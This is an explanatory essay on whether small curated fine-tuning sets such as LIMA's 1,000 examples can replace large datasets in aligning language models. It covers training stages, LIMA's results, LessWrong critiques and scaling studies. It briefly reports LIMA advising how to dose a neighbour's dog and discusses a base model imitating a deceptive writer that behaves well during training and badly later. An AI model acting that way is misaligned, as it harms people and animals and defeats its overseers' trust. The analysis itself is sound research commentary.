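# Can a small set of high-quality examples replace large-scale web data in aligning language models?

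## How a language model becomes an assistant, and what the question asks

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), assigning a probability to each possibility. ChatGPT, Claude and other familiar chatbots are language models trained further to answer requests rather than merely continue a text, and to refuse some requests. This further training is usually called alignment, though the term has more than one meaning.

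In the early 2020s, developers mostly assumed that alignment required very large collections of example tasks and many human judgments of model output. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 chosen examples and getting a competitive assistant. The idea has since reached textbooks, and Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a section titled "Data Quality: The LIMA Principle". But web data and fine-tuning examples are used at different stages of training, and most of the confusion about whether one can replace the other comes from mixing up those stages.

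### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The developer gathers text from the web, books and code, filters it, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting the parameters (the numbers inside the model) slightly each time to improve its predictions. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) says developers usually use from 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and estimates that labs collect and filter ten to twenty times what they finally use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. The result of pretraining is called a base model. Its parameters started out random, so whatever it can do with grammar, facts or code, it learned from that text.

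Many developers now add a phase called midtraining before they call the base model finished. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for a phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and instructions. It is typically smaller than pretraining and larger than the fine-tuning that follows. In their controlled runs, on models of up to a billion parameters, midtraining helped most when the target differed greatly from ordinary web text. A mix with 20% code cut the largest model's prediction error on Python, measured after fine-tuning, from 2.17 to 1.89, while a mix with general instructions had almost no effect.

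Midtraining blurs the line between a base model and an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the developers of this model family, from the Allen Institute for AI, included instruction data and worked reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of midtraining to lay the groundwork for later stages. If a thousand further examples turn such a base model into a good assistant, the midtraining data also contributed to the result.

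### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then an Arizona senator. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on the same base model, produced "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both outputs name the right president, but they differ in the text around that fact and in where they end. The gap can be wider with a direct question. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model asked about the capital of France continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

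Supervised fine-tuning closes much of this gap. The developer collects pairs of a prompt and a good response, which people or other models have written, and trains the base model to reproduce the responses. Training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{\text{pairs }(p,\,r)}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta\left(r_k \mid p,\ r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}\right)$$

Here *p* is a prompt, *r* is the response to imitate, and *k* indexes its *n* tokens. P<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the correct next token after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct token a 90% chance, 0.7 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. The loss is the sum of these penalties over every token of every response.

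Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. In fine-tuning, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. They also wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the message ends. They adjust the model in smaller steps, too. For OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, the step size fell by a factor of thirty between pretraining and fine-tuning. The loss measures how closely the model imitates the example responses, not whether a response is true or safe, which is why the quality of the pairs matters so much to everyone in the dispute.

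Preference training normally comes next, because people can often judge an answer more easily than they can specify a good one. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the better one a higher score. The gap between two scores determines the probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring response, which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the assistant to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. By Lambert's estimate, it reaches about 80% or more of the final performance with far fewer resources.

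OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for turning a language model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters.

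The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program compares a mathematics answer with the known one, or runs tests on code, so no human or reward model has to judge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift in leading labs' effort from scaling up pretraining to reinforcement learning on top of it. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or some 6,300 GPU-days. The main pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 40,700 GPU-days, based on timings published by Ettinger and colleagues. The reinforcement learning therefore took roughly 15% as many GPU-days as pretraining, and scores were still rising when the developers stopped.

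Some developers don't follow this order. The models in *Represented but misread* (2026) include Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that had reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models and then teaches their skills to a single model.

### Two million to one

Meta trained LLaMA 65B, the base model used for the 2023 result, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, two thirds of them from English web pages in the Common Crawl archive. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, so the pretraining text was nearly 1.9 million times as long.

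This overstates the gap somewhat, because fine-tuning went over the small set repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues chose their final model from versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes. Ten passes add up to 7.5 million tokens, and pretraining still used almost 190,000 times as many.

Nobody has made an assistant from a thousand examples without starting from a pretrained model. A network with random parameters could not learn English from 750,000 tokens, let alone medicine or Python. Zhou and colleagues say their result holds "given a strong pretrained language model".

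### Open-weight and fully open models

To tell what a small set of examples added, a researcher has to know what data the base model was trained on, and most developers do not publish that. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Max among recent open-weight releases, and notes that the developers of most such models document their pretraining data and full recipes only in part or not at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases also leave out the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is available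 only in its post-trained form.

Fully open models exist, and more were released in 2026. Instella-MoE's developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, from every major stage of training, along with the data mixtures and code. In September, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models with their data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The European consortium OpenEuroLLM, whose standard for "truly open" also covers documentation and evaluation metrics, followed in December with a nine-billion-parameter base model. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the data for the model's final training phase is still to come. This gap matters because developers are most likely to add instruction data in the late phases.

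Experiments in which every token of training data is known are also limited to models much smaller than the strongest ones. Instella-MoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Three questions in one

"Can a small set of high-quality examples replace large-scale web data in aligning language models?" combines three questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

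Asking whether a small set can replace the large instruction and preference datasets means comparing one post-training set with another. Lambert counts about 10,000 instruction examples for InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024, plus about a million preference examples. If a thousand examples worked as well, developers could save most of the cost of writing and rating them, but they would still need as much web text as before.

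Whether curated text can replace web text in pretraining is the question closest to the title's literal wording. The 2023 experiment provides no evidence on it, because LLaMA had already been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. "Small" also means something different here, because a curated pretraining corpus can contain billions of tokens and still be small compared with the web.

The question is whether a small set of examples can produce alignment in both senses, assistant behaviour and safe conduct. Assistant behaviour means answering requests helpfully and in the expected form. Safe conduct means declining to do harm and acting on the intended values, including in situations that are unfamiliar or designed to make the model fail. Ouyang and colleagues referred to both when they contrasted predicting the next token of a web page with following instructions "helpfully and safely", and their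 results show how unevenly the two can improve. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but toxic output fell by only about a quarter when the prompt told the model to be respectful, and two tests of social bias showed no significant gain. Lapses in conduct are also harder for a developer to detect than clumsy answers, because they may appear only under rare or hostile prompts. A good score on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of safety.

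Researchers have taken four positions on this question. Zhou and colleagues hold that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use (the superficial alignment hypothesis), so a small, well-chosen set of examples is enough. Others argue that fine-tuning also needs many examples, because adding more keeps improving what the model can do. Advocates of curated pretraining hold that filtered or purpose-written text can replace raw web text in building the base model. A fourth group would put examples of good conduct into the pretraining data, an approach that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls "Alignment from Token Zero" in its subtitle.

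The only direct disagreement is over how large the fine-tuning set needs to be. Someone could consistently believe that a thousand examples are plenty to teach a model to answer questions, that training the base model on less web text and more textbooks would have made it better, and that teaching safe behavior has to start in pretraining.

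## The case that a thousand good examples are enough

The case for a tiny fine-tuning set rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Zhou and colleagues state it, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The distribution is the whole range of text the model might produce, and a subdistribution is one manner of writing within that range. A base model can continue an encyclopedia entry, a forum argument or an exam paper, each in its own style, because its pretraining text contained all of them. Under the hypothesis, fine-tuning gets the model to write like a helpful assistant answering questions, and adds almost nothing to what it knows.

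"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model "sufficiently". The paper never defines "sufficiently", and much of the later argument depends on what that word means. To test the claim, the researchers collected exactly 1,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on them, naming the resulting model LIMA.

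### What went into the set

If fine-tuning only has to show the model one format, the responses should resemble each other, while the prompts should vary widely so that the model learns to use the format for all kinds of requests. Zhou and colleagues aimed for both, taking three quarters of their examples from websites where people answer each other's questions and requests, and writing or editing the rest.

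| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, each on one topic. The team dropped five niche communities and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects. They used temperature sampling, with a temperature of 3, to keep the largest communities, especially programming, from dominating the sample. In the usual form of this method, that setting makes a community a thousand times larger than another only ten times as likely to be chosen. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring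 questions whose titles made sense on their own, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also stripped links, images and most formatting, but left code blocks and lists.

wikiHow is a heavily moderated collection of more than 240,000 how-to articles. The title of each article became the prompt and the body became the response, with "This article" at the start changed to "The following answer". Reddit needed human judgement, because the most popular replies there are often jokes. The team picked 150 stories and poems by hand from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction to a given premise.

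For the handwritten part, the researchers split into two groups, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on their own interests and their friends'. The team used 200 of Group A's prompts for training, writing the answers themselves, and the other 50 for development. They used 230 of Group B's prompts for testing. According to a footnote, the groups had "significant contact" beforehand, so the test prompts are less independent of the training prompts than the split suggests. Many of the handwritten answers acknowledge the question before answering it, which improved results in early trials. The last 50 training examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. The team edited some of these examples to match the style of the others.

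Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree. The team answered each by refusing all or part of the request and explaining why. The training set had no other examples aimed at safety.

Judging by the average lengths in the table, the 200 wikiHow articles make up nearly half of all the tokens, and the team's own 200 examples make up about a tenth. So most of this curated set is web text that strangers wrote for one another and that voters and moderators had already sorted.

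### A few hundred updates and a choice by hand

Zhou and colleagues used the ordinary supervised loss, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They trained in batches of 32 examples, so one pass over the set took about 31 parameter updates, and all 15 passes took fewer than 500. The step size shrank tenfold over the run. They used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network's signal during training to discourage memorising, and applied it more strongly in the higher layers.

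They then had to decide which checkpoint to keep. A developer would normally watch the perplexity on text held back from training and stop when it starts to rise. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-back Stack Exchange examples rose as training continued, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, rose too. With no automatic measure they could trust, the team compared answers to the 50 development prompts and picked a checkpoint by hand, somewhere between about 160 and 310 updates into training.

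This is a mild form of human feedback that isn't counted in the 1,000 examples. Someone who repeated the recipe but stopped training where perplexity was lowest would probably have kept a worse model.

### What people preferred

The test had 300 prompts, 230 from Group B and 70 from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's, in random order and without names, and chose the better one, or neither if the difference wasn't significant. Four of the five other models were commercial, tested in their April 2023 versions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Bard. The team made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA base model on Stanford's Alpaca set of 52,000 machine-generated examples.

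| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions and got broadly similar results, though GPT-4 rated LIMA less favorably against the strongest rivals. It chose its own answers over LIMA's 66% of the time and LIMA's 19%.

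Agreement was 82% between two crowd workers and 78% between a crowd worker and GPT-4, counting half credit when only one of the two called a tie. Two people clicking at random would score about 56%, so the agreement is above chance but weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

Alpaca 65B is the most informative comparison because it's the only other model with the same base model as LIMA. LIMA's 27-point lead over it is far too large to be chance on 300 prompts. LIMA's examples were both fewer and better, so the result shows that quality can outweigh a 52-fold difference in number, but not how well 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have worked.

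The lead over DaVinci003 is weaker evidence, though it attracted more attention because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. The nine-point gap on 300 prompts is less than twice its standard error of about five points, so chance could explain it. The two models also started from different base models, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the gap came from that difference.

The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and found that 6 failed to meet the prompt's requirements. The training set had a loosely related example for 43 of the 50 prompts, so the team added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. These 20 included a request for a stand-up routine about a Californian power company in the style of George Carlin. Nine of the 20 answers were excellent, seven were acceptable and four failed.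 The failure rate was 20%, compared with 12% for the original 50, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user described a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that "will look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. The team noticed that unsafe answers were more likely when the user only implied the harm. Because only ten prompts were malicious, the true rate of safe responses to such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

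### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which property of the training data helped their model beat Alpaca with fewer examples, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time, on a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They used at least 2,000 examples per run because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size. For each test prompt, they generated five responses and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade each one for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

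To test the effect of quality, LIMA compared a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. The average grade was 3.83 with filtering and 3.33 without. To test the effect of diversity, it compared the filtered Stack Exchange model with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose content is good but whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The wikiHow model scored 3.49. The paper acknowledges that the two sites may differ in other ways. Length is an obvious one, since wikiHow responses in the main training set were more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange.

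The quantity experiment matters most to the argument because it is the only one that tested whether adding more examples of the same kind improved the results. The LIMA team trained on filtered Stack Exchange sets ranging from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, and the grades stayed flat. They concluded that the benefits of more data depend on more diverse prompts and good responses, not on number alone.

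This result supports only a narrow conclusion because all the examples came from one source. Going from 2,000 Stack Exchange answers to 32,000 mostly repeats what the model has already learned, so a plateau there does not rule out gains from 30,000 examples of new kinds of task. The team's own conclusion about diversity allows for such gains.

The other problem is that ChatGPT graded the answers on a six-level scale that doesn't mention correctness. The top grade goes to helpful, insightful answers made easy to read "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", and an equally insightful but poorly organised answer gets a 5. If the extra 30,000 examples had taught the model to make fewer factual errors or to reason better, the grades could easily have failed to show it. Because the scale rewards relevance, detail and layout, the flat scores are good evidence that the model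 had finished learning those, roughly as the hypothesis predicts, but poor evidence that there was nothing else to learn.

### Thirty conversations and six formats

The LIMA paper's most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis may be two smaller experiments in which a handful of examples greatly changed the model's behaviour.

The 1,000 training examples each contained a single prompt and response. LIMA could still refer back to earlier messages in ten live test conversations, but in six of them it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then wrote ten dialogues and adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned a new model from the same base on all 1,030 examples and held ten conversations with it, using the same opening prompts. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to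 1 in 46. Comparing whole conversations, they found the new model significantly better in seven and equal to the original in three.

An early version of LIMA also struggled when the user specified the parts an answer should have. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named elements, it wrote a general business summary for an invented café in Pittsburgh. After the team added six examples with various formatting constraints, none of them a marketing plan, the model worked through the requested elements in order.

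Thirty dialogues cannot contain enough information to teach a network how conversation works. Most likely, the base model could already track a conversation, because its pretraining text included a great many, and it learned from the dialogues when to do so. Bringing out an existing ability like this is called elicitation. Although the samples are tiny and the researchers graded the turns themselves, failures fell from 15 to one, and a drop that large is hard to explain any other way.

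The same results are also evidence against the claim that a thousand examples are enough. A thousand were not enough for conversation until the team noticed the gap and added more, and 994 were not enough for structured answers. Each kind of behaviour took only a few examples, but someone had to know that it was missing. An assistant with millions of users has to handle many more kinds of request than ten researchers would think to try, and adding a few examples for each could make the set very large. Zhou and colleagues concede that the mental effort of constructing such examples "is significant and difficult to scale up", and that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

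### The objections on LessWrong

Much of the early coverage was less careful. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that people preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time. People actually preferred LIMA's answers 18% of the time, and another 25% of comparisons were ties.

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment* is a sharply critical post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. Its author had wanted the hypothesis to be true but found the results disappointing. If it were true, a developer might build a safe and competent question-answering system by pretraining on the whole internet and then fine-tuning on a curated set of safe, competent answers.

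The first complaint is that Zhou and colleagues counted ties together with wins, and that a "tie" only meant that neither answer was significantly better. The post's author estimated what would have happened if the crowd workers had been forced to choose. The calculation assumes that each verdict reflects a hidden preference which varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and that workers name a winner only when the preference passes some threshold, equally far out in both directions. If *w* is LIMA's share of wins, *l* its share of losses, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

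$$P(\text{LIMA preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w) + \Phi^{-1}(1-l)}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-4, *w* is 0.18 and *l* is 0.57, which gives LIMA an estimated 29%. The other estimates are 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. Discarding the ties would give LIMA 24% against GPT-4, and splitting them evenly would give about 30%, so the exact method matters little. LIMA loses to GPT-4 by more than two to one under all three. The order of the models stays the same, and LIMA still beats Alpaca, which is the result that matters most for the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues worded their claim accurately, as "equivalent or strictly preferred", but these estimates contradict the impression that LIMA had nearly caught up with GPT-4.

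The post's author also objected that the team ran no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, or TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write working code, and a crowd worker comparing two fluent answers may not notice that one is wrong. One commenter disagreed, arguing that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks because benchmark questions leak into training data and many are badly designed. The commenter added that competing with GPT-4 at all meant competing with the best model then available. Another pointed out that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. The post's author accepted this and explained that MMLU was only an example of using a standard test where one exists.

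That last reply conceded more than it needed to. The idea that alignment training doesn't change MMLU scores is nearly the superficial alignment hypothesis itself, so a benchmark of knowledge or skill would have tested that hypothesis directly. Zhou and colleagues could have compared LIMA with Alpaca 65B, or with the base model, and checked whether 52,000 examples changed the scores any more than 1,000 did. Others soon ran benchmarks on models trained with small sets. In *LIMIT*, for example, Jha et al. (2023) found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good scores on two other base models. Careful selection by hand may not be essential. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and models trained on them beat models trained on the LIMA set, according to model judges.

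The post objects that the researchers wrote most of the safety prompts themselves, and anyone can build a system that they personally cannot break. It also objects that they published no safety scores for the rival models, so readers can't tell whether LIMA's 80% is good. A commenter thought that all the models had been given the same prompts, and the post's author replied that only LIMA had been tested for safety. Both were partly right, because every model had answered the 30 sensitive prompts as part of the set of 300, but only LIMA's answers had been graded for safety. The team could have supplied the missing comparison by grading 150 more responses.

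The post is less convincing when it says that RLHF was designed for safety and consistency rather than to raise users' preferences, because OpenAI's InstructGPT team measured their success largely by whether labellers preferred the output. But the underlying worry is sound. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers 90% of the time and abuses the user the other 10% could still win a comparison by average preference, even though nobody should want to deploy it.

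The last objection is theoretical, and the post's author calls it an idiosyncratic opinion. A base model learned to predict many kinds of writer, some of them harmful or dishonest. A deceptive writer could have produced every good response in the fine-tuning set while intending to behave badly later, so the examples cannot rule that writer out. RLHF might, because it trains the model to do something other than predict text. One commenter called this a non-sequitur, since the hypothesis doesn't imply that bad responses will be eliminated. The post's author replied that the objection was to the corollary, and granted that "sufficiently" might mean no more than responding safely 80% of the time. But a deceptive writer could also have produced a million good responses, so the argument, if correct, is a reason to distrust supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of any size.

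Another commenter attributed the disagreement to different meanings of "alignment". A developer may call a model 99.7% aligned because 99.7% of its responses are good, while someone worried about catastrophe wants to be 99.7% confident that the model will never do serious harm, whatever anyone types into it. Nearly all of LIMA's evidence concerns assistant behaviour rather than safety.

### From the result to the hypothesis

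Zhou and colleagues wrote that LIMA's ability to compete with the best models after so little fine-tuning "strongly supports" their hypothesis. The inference is persuasive for LIMA, since a set this small, nearly half of it from wikiHow, could not have supplied most of what the model knew.

The hypothesis is more general than that, since it covers all alignment, including fine-tuning on a million examples. Showing that a little data is enough for one level of performance doesn't establish whether more data would reach a higher one. GPT-4's answers won 57% of the comparisons, but the result doesn't show whether that advantage came from a better base model, more post-training, or both. Only the quantity ablation directly tests whether more examples help, and it used one source of data, a 7-billion-parameter model and a grader whose instructions never mentioned correctness.

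The win rates are out of date. OpenAI announced that DaVinci003 would be unavailable from January 2024, and Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gives November 2024 as the retirement date for the first Claude models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 shut down in March 2026. Outsiders can no longer test these models on new prompts. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind the ablation grades, to shut down in October 2026. A 43% score against the GPT-4 of April 2023 doesn't show how a thousand-example model would compare with a current assistant.

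The hypothesis has lasted much better than the scores. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how safety training comes undone, cites two findings in its favour: alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, and tokens that mark style. The hypothesis has also remained vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", which let supporters and critics argue about different things, and it proposes a formal definition. The idea has also spread to robotics. *YUBI-STAG* (2026), on models that control robots using camera images and spoken or written instructions, takes the hypothesis as a starting point but calls its strong form contested, because an aligned model's style can be recovered from the base model while competence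 at tasks keeps growing with more post-training data.

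## The case that fine-tuning needs many examples too

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly agree with Zhou and colleagues that a few examples can change the style of a model's answers. But developers also fine-tune models to solve problems, write working code and follow complicated instructions, and the critics argue that these abilities keep improving with more data long after the style has settled. LIMA's win rates could easily fail to show that improvement.

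*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) makes this case in the most detail. They measured accuracy on questions with known answers and concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They take it to mean that a small number of examples can "saturate" a model's performance on a task. The LIMA paper claims less than this, only that a small set can tune a model "sufficiently". Accuracy that keeps rising with more examples refutes the stronger claim, but it refutes the LIMA paper's claim only if "sufficiently" means close to the best the model could do.

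### Accuracy as the data grows

The researchers fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on one task at a time. For the smaller models they used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier if the dataset ran out. They made three passes over each set. In every case, accuracy followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the percentage score, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. A larger *b* means that extra data helps less. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, so 1,000 examples should give

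$$P = 19.47 \times 1000^{1/7.66} \approx 19.47 \times 2.46 \approx 48$$

The measured score was 46.5%. The same curve gives about 36% for 100 examples and 62% for all 7,500. Each doubling of the data raises the score by a little over 9% of its previous value, so on this curve the score keeps rising, but each additional percentage point takes more examples than the last. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

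*b* varies a great deal between tasks. The last column of this table shows the relative rise in score from ten times as much data, calculated from the fitted values for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Training data | Examples | *b* | Rise from tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths problems | GSM8K training split | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
| SubQA, questions that need two facts in sequence | SubQA training split | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
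| IFEval, following explicit instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| IFEval | Dolly | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| HumanEval+, short programs | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

For maths and two-step questions, a model trained on only 1,000 examples would perform worse than it could with more. The case for more examples is much weaker for coding, where the score rises only from 33% to 40% between 100 and 10,000 examples. In the two IFEval rows, the benefit of more examples also depends on which examples they are. Conifer's prompts are full of constraints, as IFEval's are, whereas Dolly's simple requests look little like the test.

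The fits also support part of the hypothesis. By the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B scores 36% on maths after 100 examples, while the older Llama 2 7B scores 22% after 7,500, so 75 times as much fine-tuning data did not make up for a weaker base model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the curves for different models never crossed, meaning the better base model scored higher at every amount of fine-tuning data.

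### Format errors and reasoning errors

A model's score could rise just because it learned to format its answers as the test expects, which would be a superficial improvement. To check for this, the researchers collected the wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. GPT-4o labelled each one for formatting and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in the maths problems. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

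Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. This is the study's best evidence that the later gains go beyond style. The early drop in format errors also confirms what Zhou and colleagues said about style, with a tenth of their data.

The paper also relies on the correlation between the number of reasoning errors and the total number of mistakes, which had an *r*² of 0.98 for maths, compared with 0.93 for format errors. This adds little, because each correlation is based on only a few training sizes and most wrong answers to a maths problem contain a reasoning error anyway.

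### A judge that preferred the wrong answers

The paper's most informative experiment compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task. The researchers measured both models' accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | Accuracy, LIMA set | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model | Neither |
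|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On maths, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model in 84.4% of all comparisons, and in nearly every comparison that had a winner, although the LIMA model was right less than a third as often as the task-trained model. The accuracy figures imply that the task-trained model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so if both measurements used the same responses, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all the problems.

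The likely reason is style, since GSM8K's model solutions are terse chains of sub-questions that end with a marker and a number, while LIMA's examples teach a model to explain things like a helpful assistant. On the two-step questions, the judge did prefer the more accurate model, but nobody could have told from the win rates alone whether the preferred model was more accurate.

Other judges have the same weakness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four model judges to rate responses on five criteria and give an overall verdict. The verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratings for style, compared with 0.88 for correctness. The researchers then altered one model's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Getting an important fact wrong in each response cut the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone cut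 it by 96%.

One objection to the maths comparison is that the 1,000 task examples came from the benchmark's own training split. Unlike the LIMA model, the task-trained model had therefore learned from problems like those in the test, with solutions in the same layout.

One possible explanation for the upward trend is that the models had already seen the test questions in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the maths test on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and found the same trend, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it. But results on GSM1k don't show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of maths.

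Much of the gap probably comes from knowing what form of answer the test expects. On the fitted curve, 100 task examples bring the score to about 36%, so roughly two thirds of the 32-point gap appears while the model is still learning the format. But format can't account for most of the later rise, from 36% to 62%, because format errors had already levelled off.

Both models were fine-tuned on the same number of examples, so the comparison doesn't test whether 1,000 is too few. It shows that maths examples bring out a model's maths ability much better than a general set does, and that a judge can miss the difference completely. The evidence about quantity comes from the scaling curves.

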